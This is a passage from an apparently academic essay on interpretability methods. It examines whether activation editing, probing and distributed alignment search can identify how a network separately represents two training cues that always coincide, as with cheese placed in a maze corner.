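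Yet their own experiments also show how much a well-chosen environment can reveal. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to navigate a grid in which a key normally opened a door on the way to the goal. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves were towards the key. They also used probes to look inside the model but made no edits, so their results support examining an agent's internals but don't directly support editing them.

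This reply weakens the first half of the dilemma. The edit and the matching input still give the same answer, but the edit isn't redundant if nobody can produce the input, and that equality becomes the reason to trust the edit. However, a researcher who can't produce the input also can't check that it would lead to the edited activation. The reply doesn't affect the second half, because the difficulty of building an environment is no evidence that any environment matches the edit. The best available check is indirect. Researchers can test whether the same editing method makes correct predictions for cues they can separate, as Perales Valdes and Garg did when they compared their edited robot with one that received the other instruction.

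### Moving the cheese and moving one record of it

Another reply is that the edit and the new environment measure different things. Moving the real cheese can change everything in the network that depends on the cheese, while an edit changes one part and leaves the rest as it was. The new environment therefore gives the total effect of moving the cheese, and the edit gives the effect mediated by that part, usually called the indirect effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the indirect effect as a common measure in patching research.

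To see the difference, give the small network two records of the cheese's position, a₁ and a₂, and one record of the corner's, b:

output = 0.4·a₁ + 0.3·a₂ + 0.3·b.

With everything at 1, the output is 1. If the real cheese moves to 5 and the corner stays at 1, both a₁ and a₂ become 5 and the output is 3.8, so the total effect is 2.8. If the researcher instead changes only a₁ to 5, the output is 2.6 and the mediated effect is 1.6. Changing only a₂ to 5 gives a mediated effect of 1.2.

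Here the two mediated effects add up to the total, but only because the later layers add the two records together. They might instead use whichever record is smaller, or whichever is larger, with a weight of 0.7:

| How the later layers use a₁ and a₂ | Real cheese moves from 1 to 5 | Edit to a₁ alone | Edit to a₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Smaller of the two | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
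| Larger of the two | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

All three networks respond identically when the real cheese moves. In the second network, a researcher who edits one record at a time will find no effect and could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the cheese.

No maze produces the state in which a₁ is 5 and a₂ is 1, since both record the same cheese. The second half of the dilemma therefore applies, but it is not a problem if the researcher is asking which route the information takes. In the first network, 1.6 is a correct answer to that question, and the researcher could not get it by rearranging the maze. The objection does hold if the researcher uses 1.6 to predict how far the agent would follow real cheese, for which the correct figure is 2.8. People usually want that prediction when they ask which of two cues an agent has learned to pursue.

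An edit that changes both records does give 2.8, but it also produces exactly the state that a maze with the cheese at 5 and the corner at 1 would produce, which brings back the first half of the dilemma. The more completely an edit moves the encoded cheese, the closer it comes to being just a substitute for a new maze. Mini and colleagues had to move the real cheese to learn that their own edits were incomplete.

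## Do networks represent two always co-occurring cues separately?

An edit can change the encoded position of the cheese without changing that of the corner only if the network represents the two separately. Training doesn't guarantee this, because when the cheese is always in the corner, representing that one location is enough to get the full reward. The network might represent only the cheese, only the corner, both separately, or a single blend of the two.

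The two-number maze network recorded the two cues separately. Suppose instead that its middle layer holds just one number, which the network outputs unchanged. A researcher who has only the training mazes finds that this number tracks the cheese's position perfectly. They take a maze where both cues are at 1, set the number to 5, and believe they have changed where the network represents the cheese.

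| What the middle layer records | Output after the edit | Output in a real maze with the cheese at 5 and the corner at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | 5 | 5 |
| Corner only | 5 | 1 |
| A blend, 0.7 × cheese + 0.3 × corner | 5 | 3.8 |
| Both separately, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If the network stores a single record for both cues, the edit gives 5 no matter what the agent would do in the real maze. The earlier layers have already set how much each cue counts, so editing their result can't reveal those weights. An output of 3.8 doesn't prove that the records are separate either, because the network that stores the average of the two positions twice also returns 3.8 after the edit.

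### What gradient descent does when the cues agree

The simplest case is a linear model that has to output t and receives t twice, once from each cue:

output = u·t + v·t.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. Both inputs are t, so both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference u − v keeps its initial value. If u starts at 0.3 and v at 0.1, training raises each by 0.3, to 0.6 and 0.4. If the starting values are swapped, u ends at 0.4 and v at 0.6, and both models fit the training data perfectly.

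Adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes the model end up relying equally on both cues, whatever its initial weights. Errors on the training data push the sum u + v back up whenever it falls below 1, but nothing restores the difference u − v, so it shrinks to zero.

Cues rarely reach a network with equal strength, since a large, bright object affects more of an image than a small, dim one. If cue A enters as k·t and cue B as t, a perfect model needs k·u + v = 1. Each change to u is now k times the change to v, so a model that starts from zero always has u = k·v, and it finishes at

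u = k/(k² + 1), v = 1/(k² + 1).

Of the models that fit perfectly, this one also has the smallest sum of squared weights, and training with light weight decay ends close to it from any starting point. Cue A supplies k·u = k²/(k² + 1) of the output. When k = 3, the weights are 0.3 and 0.1, and A supplies 90%. Brown and Young's model of their maze agents divides credit by the same rule, with salience in place of strength.

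The split depends on the training method. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients. If u and v started at zero, Adam would raise them at about the same rate, and A would supply only 75%. Either way, a model can put weight on a feature just because it accompanies a useful one. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) also demonstrates this with a small linear model.

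The argument extends to the first layer of a deeper network. Each unit in that layer has its own u and v, and its gradient is still an error signal multiplied by the input, however complicated the later layers are. If the cues are equally strong and there is no weight decay, every unit's u − v stays at its random initial value. Enough weight decay removes these differences, so every unit responds only to the sum of the cues. A maze with the cheese at 5 and the corner at 1 would then produce the same activations as one with both at 3, and a researcher would find no separate representations to edit.

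Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) derive a more general version in *Gradient Starvation* for very wide networks, whose output is roughly linear in their parameters. With weight decay, the best parameters are a weighted sum of the training examples, so they have no component in a direction along which every example is zero, such as the difference between two inputs that always agree.

In a real image, no single input represents the cheese or the corner, and a network may need several layers to compute a cue. The linear case explains why training does not push a network to record the difference between the cues, but only experiments can show what deep networks do.

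### The easier cue dominates

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of image classifier on pictures in which several cues each determined the label perfectly. In one set of simple drawings, the cues were colour, shape, scale and orientation. They then tested the classifiers on new combinations, such as a familiar shape in the wrong colour.

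All three classifiers followed colour almost completely. Two scored about 33% on every other cue, which is chance with three labels, while the third relied slightly on the others. The order of preference barely changed across ten random starts. When the researchers left colour out of the correlated set, scale became the dominant cue, so the classifiers could learn from scale but mostly didn't while colour was available. The researchers' explanation is that far more settings of a network's parameters implement a simple cue than a complex one.

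The results for photographs of faces were less clear. The classifiers generally relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, but no combination of these tendencies explained their perfect accuracy on matched photographs. They were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled.

These tests measure what a classifier outputs, and a classifier that ignores shape could still encode it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked at the activations. They trained the image networks AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of textured, coloured shapes. In one dataset each shape always had its own colour, and in another each shape always had its own texture, so either cue was enough to predict the label. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes to predict each cue from the activations.

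In both networks, colour was always much easier to decode than shape, and shape was always much easier to decode than texture. Shape was even harder to decode than before training in two of AlexNet's layers when it was paired with colour, as was texture in one layer when it was paired with shape. A network with random weights already carries some information about most visual features, and training on a perfectly correlated pair had partly destroyed it. The cues ranked in the same order when the researchers decoded them from an untrained network.

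The weaker cue could often still be partly decoded, so there is something to edit. But a decoder can detect a faint trace of a cue that later layers never learned to use. If editing that trace has no effect, the result may be correct, because the network ignores the cue. If the edit does have an effect, it may be because later layers are receiving activations they weren't trained on.

According to the paper's appendix, Hermann and Lampinen trained and validated the decoders on pictures in which shape, colour and texture were uncorrelated. This was necessary because, on the original training pictures, a decoder could have predicted every shape from the network's representation of colour, and would have scored perfectly even if the network had discarded shape. Their result is good evidence that networks favour one of two always-matched cues, but they could not have obtained it with only the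 training pictures.

A second experiment used strings of binary numbers. One feature was easy to compute, and the other required an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature once that one matched the label about 80% of the time. The researchers could decode the harder feature reliably only when the network was using it. More powerful decoders with four times as much data did little better, which suggests that the network had not just switched to a more complicated code for the harder feature.

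### How one cue stops another from being learned

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one likely reason networks can fail to learn both cues. A network learns from its errors. Once it can classify an example confidently from one cue, its error on that example is close to zero, so it learns little about the second cue from it.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two curved clusters of points. When no straight line could separate the clusters, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis. They also prove that, in a simplified network with two linked features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

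The theorem defines features as independent directions in the training data. If two cues are scaled copies of each other, they form one direction, so the theorem doesn't determine how much the network relies on each. The theorem fits cues like colour and shape better, because each can predict the label while the pictures still vary in other ways.

Pezeshki and colleagues also propose replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. They tested this on images of digits whose colours usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, but also learned the digits' shapes. However, colour matched the label in only 80% to 90% of the training images, so learning shape helped the network classify the rest.

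More recent theory suggests that such exceptions matter a great deal. LaBonte and Muthukumar (*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, 2026) study a two-layer network that can classify every example correctly by computing an XOR, or nearly every example by reading a single input, the shortcut. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If the share of examples that contradict the shortcut shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, the trained network classifies nearly all the examples that fit the shortcut correctly and nearly all the others incorrectly. This happens even when there is enough data that the network would have learned the XOR if the shortcut were absent.

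They report preliminary evidence of a different outcome when a fixed share of examples contradicts the shortcut. The network eventually learns the XOR without forgetting the shortcut, and its neurons divide into two groups, one for each. An edit could work well on such a network, but the network learned its separate codes from examples in which the cues disagreed.

### When neither cue is easier

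When two perfectly correlated cues are about equally easy to learn, the linear case predicts that the starting weights will determine which one the network relies on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) come close to testing this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to explain why Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to reach a yellow line, preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, varying only the random seed within each group. The seed determines an agent's initial weights and the mazes it trains on.

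An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. Against a black background, the yellow line therefore looked the same in the red and green grids and was invisible in the blue grid, so the red and green signals were perfectly correlated cues of equal strength. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave 100 trained agents a choice between a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference.

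These preferences partly explain the original choice between the gem and the red line. An agent that finds its goal through the green signal can see a yellow gem but not a red line. Across agents, the preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice between two colour signals, so a researcher looking for separate "colour" and "shape" codes in these agents might have edited the wrong pair of variables.

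The random seed could also produce rare exceptions. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. So a finding about how one network encodes two cues may not hold for another trained the same way.

The split between red and green agrees with the linear prediction but doesn't prove it. The colours of the walls and the mouse could also favour one signal, and the researchers did not compare the agents' preferences with their initial weights.

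### Cues that nearly always agree

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct a list of features, and found that they preferred to store correlated features in separate, perpendicular directions. This well-known result seems to point the other way, but the features in each pair are correlated only in when they are active. They are always zero together or active together, but each active feature takes its own random value between 0 and 1. The pair might be (0.2, 0.9) on one example and (0.7, 0.1) on the next, so a network that stored only one of the values would reconstruct the other badly.

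When the networks lacked room for both features in a pair, a and b, they kept (a + b)/√2 and dropped (a − b)/√2. With these random values, the mean square of the sum term is 7/12 when the pair is active, and that of the difference term is 1/12. The difference term therefore carries much less information, but still enough to be worth storing when there is room. If a and b were always equal, the difference term would always be zero, and a network would gain nothing by storing it, even with room to spare.

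*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to more realistic correlations, taken from the words that occur together in Wikipedia articles. The networks often gave related words overlapping codes, so that the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". This was more common when the networks had little capacity or were trained with weight decay. Weight decay favours shared codes because it penalizes squared weights. Separate codes for d features need a total squared weight of about d, whereas a shared code with m dimensions needs only m. Two cues that always agree need just one dimension, so sharing halves the squared weight without making reconstruction of the training data any worse.

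In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied properties that are closely but not perfectly correlated. They trained 4,260 models intended to give each property of an image its own number. In one dataset of simple 3D scenes, an object's size closely followed the viewing angle. On a scale where higher scores mean two properties are harder to separate, this pair scored 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair.

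The models had typically learned two numbers that each involved both properties. One changed size and angle together along the line of correlation, and the other represented small departures from that line. Träuble and colleagues prove that such models must mix the properties in this way to fit the data perfectly, because they treat their internal numbers as independent. If size and angle each had their own number, the model would also generate combinations that never appear in the data.

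The mixed code still held enough information to separate the properties. One model could reconstruct objects with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and labels for only 100 images lowered the average score for the pair from 0.38 to 0.17. But the second number in the code could develop only because size and angle sometimes deviated slightly from their usual pattern, and with perfect correlation there would have been no deviations for it to encode.

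*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which each neuron in a simple network should encode a single variable. The network must reconstruct its inputs using as little activity and weight as possible, and its neurons' activity can't go below zero. If the data include every combination of extreme values (low-low, low-high, high-low and high-high for two variables), the best code gives the variables separate neurons, even if they are correlated. If some of these combinations are missing, mixed neurons can be more efficient, and in one example removing a single data point changed the best code. Two cues that always agree never produce the low-high or high-low combinations, and they don't meet the conditions for separate neurons.

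Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained more complicated networks. Leaving out corner combinations mixed the codes much more than adding correlations that kept every corner. An edit can still be possible when neurons are mixed, because a direction that spans several neurons may isolate one variable. But mixed neurons are a problem for edits like those of Mini and colleagues, which change whole channels.

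### Codes that pretraining has already supplied

The networks discussed so far had to learn both cues from data in which the cues agree. A language model, by contrast, has usually learned from a wide range of text before anyone trains it on a narrow task. If the two cues varied separately in that text, the model may already represent them separately.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, provide indirect evidence. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The model carried both habits over to other conversations. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction, "You always speak in Spanish", and removed it for the test. The model now replied in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model replied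 in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

The training answers were the same in each case and never separated the two habits, so the model must have been able to separate them by other means. Another experiment supports the view that it used earlier learning. The researchers taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character named Alice writes in capitals and another named Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that depended on such an association worked only after the model had learned it. Still, Spanish and capitals are features of a model's output, whereas the cheese and the corner are features of the input. Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts without editing activations, so their results don't show where or how the model encodes each habit.

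Encoding two cues separately doesn't determine which one a model will follow. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. Control tasks in which only one rule fitted the labels showed that versions with little pretraining did encode the grammatical feature, but they still strongly preferred the superficial rule. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference for easier-to-extract features in models fine-tuned with rewards.

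The linear case suggests why separate codes might survive fine-tuning. Training on cues that always agree doesn't change the weights along the difference between them. Those weights are random in a new network but may contain something useful in a pretrained one. Weight decay could still erase them, given enough time. In a deep network, changes made for one cue can also damage the code for another, as happened to shape and texture in Hermann and Lampinen's networks.

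Some training methods already use representations learned in pretraining. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes chosen concept directions from a language model's activations during fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds a direction from the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights, without labels for the concept. It then alters the weight updates to block the new correlation, but still lets the model use what it had already learned along that direction.

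## Can one cue's representation be identified if the cues never vary apart?

Even if a network represents the cheese and the corner separately, a researcher still has to find out which part of its activations encodes which. The two representations are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. When the cues always agree, a researcher can learn from the training data how the network encodes their shared value, but not how it would encode a difference between them.

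### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for networks that spread one variable over many units. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might implement, with named variables for the quantities it computes along the way.
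2. They pick a layer and rotate its axes. A rotation R turns the activation h into new coordinates Rh, and the researcher assigns some of these coordinates to one of the algorithm's variables.
3. They run the network on a base input and a source input, replace the assigned coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, rotate back, and let the later layers finish.
4. They run the algorithm on the base input with its variable set to the value it has on the source input. The algorithm's output is the counterfactual label, the answer that the network should give after the patch if it implements the algorithm.
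5. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's answers match the labels more closely. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The patched activation in step 3 is

R⁻¹((I − D)·R·h_base + D·R·h_source),

where I is the identity matrix and D is a matrix that keeps the assigned coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Grant and colleagues use the same formula with any invertible linear map in place of the rotation. Researchers then measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

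Geiger and colleagues illustrate the rotation with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20°. The network then adds the two hidden numbers, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Suppose we copy the first hidden number from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). In the algorithm, the matching change makes p and q both true, so the correct output is "true". But the hidden numbers become about 0.60 and 0.94, the result is −0.26, and the network outputs "false". If we rotate the axes back by 20° before copying, each coordinate equals one input, and copying a coordinate always gives the correct output.

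On the two-pairs task, DAS reached an IIA of up to 100%, compared with 60% for groups of units. It also reached 100% on BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues tested on pairs of sentences differing in one word. The variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second search split the coordinates for this relation into representations of the individual words, with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so the perfect score had not shown what the coordinates encoded.

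### The same patch with two different labels

The counterfactual labels come from the algorithm, so the researcher has to choose an algorithm before the search starts. Suppose the source maze has both cues at 5 and the base maze has both at 1.

| What the patch copies | Label from "go to the cheese" | Label from "go to the corner" |
|---|---|---|
| The record of the cheese | 5 | 1 |
| The record of the corner | 1 | 5 |
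| Both records | 5 | 5 |

The two algorithms give the same label when the patch copies both records. Their labels differ only when it copies one record, and no training maze shows what the agent does in that case.

This matters more because the wrong labels don't lead to a low IIA. In the two-number network with a weight of 0.7 on the cheese and 0.3 on the corner, moving from the base state (1, 1) to the source state (5, 5) is a step of (4, 4), which lies entirely along the direction (1, 1)/√2. Patching along that direction copies the whole step and gives an output of 5. Patching along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, copies nothing, because the two states don't differ along it, and the output stays at 1.

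If the researcher names the direction (1, 1)/√2 "cheese" and the perpendicular one "corner", the network matches "go to the cheese" on every pair of training mazes. If the names are swapped, it matches "go to the corner" just as well. DAS can therefore reach an IIA of 100% for either algorithm, although the network follows a mixture of the two cues. Copying the first hidden number alone gave 3.8, which fits neither algorithm, but that test assumed that the first number records the cheese. DAS instead searches for the direction that records the cue, and it can match the labels by choosing one that changes both cues.

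More training mazes wouldn't expose the mistake, since they would give the same perfect score. Checking for unnatural activations wouldn't expose it either, because the patch produces (5, 5), an ordinary training activation. The benchmark *MIB* treats each match between the network and an algorithm as evidence for that algorithm, but here every match supports both algorithms equally.

Wu and colleagues, who developed DAS, accept the general point in their reply to Makelov and colleagues. They write that causal abstraction can show only that a known set of interventions from the data distribution fails to distinguish a network from a program, not that the two have the same structure. They suggest aligning more of the hidden layer to narrow the options, but in the two-number network the two directions already account for the whole layer.

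### A network that stores a sum and a difference

The ambiguity remains even if the researcher knows that the network records both cues in full. Suppose the hidden layer holds half the sum of the cues and half their difference:

s = (a + b)/2, d = (a − b)/2,

where a is the cheese's position and b the corner's. Anyone who knows this code can recover the cues, because a = s + d and b = s − d. Throughout training, d is 0, so the base maze gives (1, 0) and the source maze gives (5, 0).

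Patching s alone gives (5, 0), which moves both cues to 5. Moving only one cue requires patching along a diagonal. The step from base to source is (4, 0), and its component along (1, 1)/√2 is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2) and produces (3, 2). Similarly, patching along (1, −1)/√2 adds (2, −2) and produces (3, −2).

If the agent puts a weight of 0.7 on the cheese, its later layers compute 0.7(s + d) + 0.3(s − d) = s + 0.4d. Another network could have the same later layers but use (b − a)/2 as its second number instead of (a − b)/2.

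| Direction patched | Edited state | Output | Cues if the second number is (a − b)/2 | Cues if the second number is (b − a)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 | a = 5, b = 5 | a = 5, b = 5 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 2) | 3.8 | a = 5, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 5 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (3, −2) | 2.2 | a = 1, b = 5 | a = 5, b = 1 |

The two networks produce the same activations in training and the same output after every edit, but they behave differently in a real maze with the cheese at 5 and the corner at 1. There, the network that stores (a − b)/2 goes to 3.8, and the one that stores (b − a)/2 goes to 2.2. A researcher who has only the training mazes can measure the effect of each patch exactly and still not know which cue it moved.

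The scale is unknown too. If the network stored the whole difference, a − b, the state (3, 2) would mean a = 4 and b = 2. In a layer with hundreds of numbers, the difference could also lie along any of hundreds of directions.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) divide a representation into blocks of numbers, one block per concept, and work out which changes of encoding preserve every causal abstraction built on the blocks. Any reversible change within a block does, and so does reordering the numbers. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction. Replacing the positions of the cheese and the corner with half their sum, s, and half their difference, d, mixes the two cues. Moving the cheese to 5 while leaving the corner at b then means setting s to (5 + b)/2 and d to (5 − b)/2. Both values depend on b, so no fixed setting of either number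 works for every corner position.

Swapping two whole blocks is harmless in this theorem only because it assumes that each concept's name moves with its block. A researcher who has never seen the cheese and the corner apart doesn't know which name belongs to which block, so a swap reverses their conclusion.

### Variables that always change together

The same problem arises in causal representation learning, which tries to recover the variables behind complex observations such as video. In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) consider sequences of images in which someone sometimes intervenes on the underlying variables. The learner knows which variables each intervention targeted, but not their new values. Lippe and colleagues prove that if interventions only ever target two variables together, or never target either, then in some systems the two can't be identified separately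 from the data.

Their example is a ball that moves in two dimensions. If its horizontal and vertical positions both follow bell-shaped distributions whose spread stays the same over time, any two perpendicular axes describe the motion equally well. Interventions that always affect both coordinates give no reason to prefer one pair of axes over another. The theorem shows only that such systems exist, so other regularities might still separate the variables in some cases.

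Perfectly correlated cues are harder to identify than the ball's coordinates. The ball can move horizontally without moving vertically, so an observer can see that there are two dimensions, but in the training mazes the cheese's position never varies relative to the corner's. Lippe and colleagues aim to recover only the part of each variable that the interventions change. A similarly limited aim in the maze would be to find where the network represents the cues' shared position, and training data are enough for that.

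The problem also affects methods designed for language models. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses sparse shift autoencoders, which learn concepts from pairs of texts that differ in several ways. The method provably recovers the concepts that change if the pairs are varied enough. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it will not recover either one separately.

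### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS originally used rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem that any algorithm for a task can be found in any network once the change of coordinates may be any reversible function. It rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
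- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can act like a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the map can assign that activation whatever variable values the algorithm requires for the input. After a patch, the map can send the new combination of values to any activation that produces the required label.

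Sutter and colleagues found in experiments that even the fifth assumption was unnecessary. Using reversible neural networks as maps, they reached an IIA of over 80% on the two-pairs task in a small network with random weights. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, they reached 100% in language models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models had learned nothing about names, so the map must have supplied the computation.

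These maps did fail one test, with low IIA on sentences containing names that were absent from the search. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to such analyses. Testing for it is a useful safeguard when the new inputs vary in the relevant way, but new training mazes don't, because the cheese is always in the corner.

### Assuming that the code is linear

The obvious way to exclude lookup tables is to allow only linear maps, assuming that networks encode each variable along fixed directions. Some evidence supports this restriction. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the names task, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think this supports linear codes but say they can't justify the inference formally. They advise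 using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear code.

A linear map can still find structure that training did not create. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights that performed at chance on the two-pairs task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, explain how linear maps can give misleading results in trained models. Suppose one direction in a layer separates the inputs by some feature, and another direction controls the output. If the inputs are separated well enough, an invertible linear map can always link the two directions, so that patching the feature appears to control the output even if the model doesn't connect them. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

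To demonstrate this, the researchers invented a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They searched for it in the language model Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Patching the subject's gender then changed the verb's number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

They also searched Llama 3.1 8B for a more plausible variable, whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers, and found it with the same kind of map. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depended on them. They acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss.

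An agent that follows the corner but keeps an unused record of the cheese could mislead a researcher in the same way. DAS could link the unused record to the direction that sets the agent's destination, and the researcher would conclude that the agent follows the cheese. Checks for hidden pathways might miss this, because that direction can be active on ordinary inputs.

Linear methods also have trouble separating a feature from others that occur with it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for a concept are often very accurate while relying heavily on features that only accompany it. Several directions can also have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that if the later layers respond roughly linearly, adding any direction those layers ignore to a steering vector doesn't change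 its effect.

The paper's experiments are harder to interpret. Two methods of finding a sentiment vector in a Llama model gave vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) but had similar effects. This could mean that many directions control sentiment. It could also mean that neither vector changed sentiment much, since two effective vectors that point in opposite directions should push sentiment opposite ways.

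Linearity doesn't solve the basic problem, because the network that stores a sum and a difference is completely linear, and so is its counterpart with the opposite sign.

### Tracing the weights from the input

A researcher who can read the network's weights has more information than the activations alone provide. In the network that stores (a − b)/2, the weight from the cheese to the second number is +½ and the weight from the corner is −½. The researcher can determine both the sign and the scale of the difference from these weights, without running the network on a new maze.

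Suppose the two inputs to the "p and q" network had always agreed, so that the only examples were (0, 0) and (1, 1). After the axes are rotated back, copying either coordinate from one example into the other gives the correct label, "false". DAS would therefore score 100% whichever coordinate the researcher called p. The input weights show which coordinate is actually p, because the correct rotation is the one that undoes them.

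This approach assumes that the researcher knows which inputs make up each cue, and that the weights combine in a new maze as they do in the training mazes. In a deep network, many units output zero until their input passes a threshold, so the effective weight from the cheese to a later layer depends on which units are active. Separating the cues may change which ones are. Another problem is that the corner is an arrangement of walls, so no single set of weights carries it into the network.

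A researcher who knows which pixels make up the cheese could also move those pixels and run the network on the altered picture. This would account for every threshold and be more reliable than tracing the weights by hand. Tracing the weights doesn't require a working simulator, but the researcher still has to know what a separated cue would look like at the input.

### Relying on a convolutional map

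Mini and colleagues' maze agent processes its image with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every location. A filter that responds to cheese in the top-right corner should respond the same way to cheese at the bottom left, so moving the cheese should only move the pattern in that filter's channel. A researcher could find the pattern in a training maze and shift it to another square, leaving the other channels unchanged, to predict how the network would encode cheese in a place where it never appeared in training.

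Shared filters also make each training maze more informative. If the maze contains other spots with walls above and to the right but no cheese, the researcher can check whether the channel activates there. If it doesn't, the channel isn't just detecting walls.

However, network 1 trained with the cheese always in the corner, so its training mazes can't rule out a filter that responds only to cheese with walls on those two sides. Such a filter would work perfectly in training but would not respond to cheese in the open. The researcher would then insert a pattern there that real cheese would not produce. Filters near the edge of an image also cover the filler values beyond its border, so a response in the corner may partly reflect the edge.

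The eleven channels that Mini and colleagues found tracked the cheese even in squares where it had never been during training. This is encouraging, but their network had trained with the cheese in as many as 25 squares.

The edit also has to come before the network combines information from different locations. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) studies an image classifier trained on pictures of objects with handwritten digits that tended to match the object's class. The classifier's convolutional layers kept the object and the digit apart in the spatial map, but the next layer mixed them by averaging each channel over the whole map. Location could separate the object and digit because they appeared in different places. In network 1's training mazes, the cheese and the corner are in the same place, so a researcher has to use the channels to tell them apart.

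### Borrowing data from outside the task

If the cues vary separately somewhere else, such as in a language model's pretraining text, a researcher can learn a cue's representation there and apply it to the task. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a test based on this idea. A classifier predicts people's professions from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model, using data in which profession and gender are correlated. The researchers switch off the features that encode gender and measure accuracy on a balanced set. The score depends on correctly identifying the gender features and on having balanced data for the final measurement.

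Using data from outside the task to identify a cue's representation assumes that the network represents the cue the same way within the task. But training on the task may have changed the representation, or the representation may depend on context. The outside data can also contain correlations of their own.

Training data alone allow a partial check of whether a code estimated from outside data still applies in the training mazes. Suppose that, in the outside data, moving the cheese one unit adds the vector u to the activation and moving the corner one unit adds v. If the code is linear and still applies, moving both cues together in the training mazes should add u + v. In the network that stores a sum and a difference, u is (½, ½) and v is (½, −½), so the total is (1, 0), which matches the training mazes. A different total would show that the code had changed. A matching total doesn't prove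 that the code is the same, because swapping u and v, or adding a vector to one and subtracting it from the other, leaves their sum unchanged.

### Stating the assumptions

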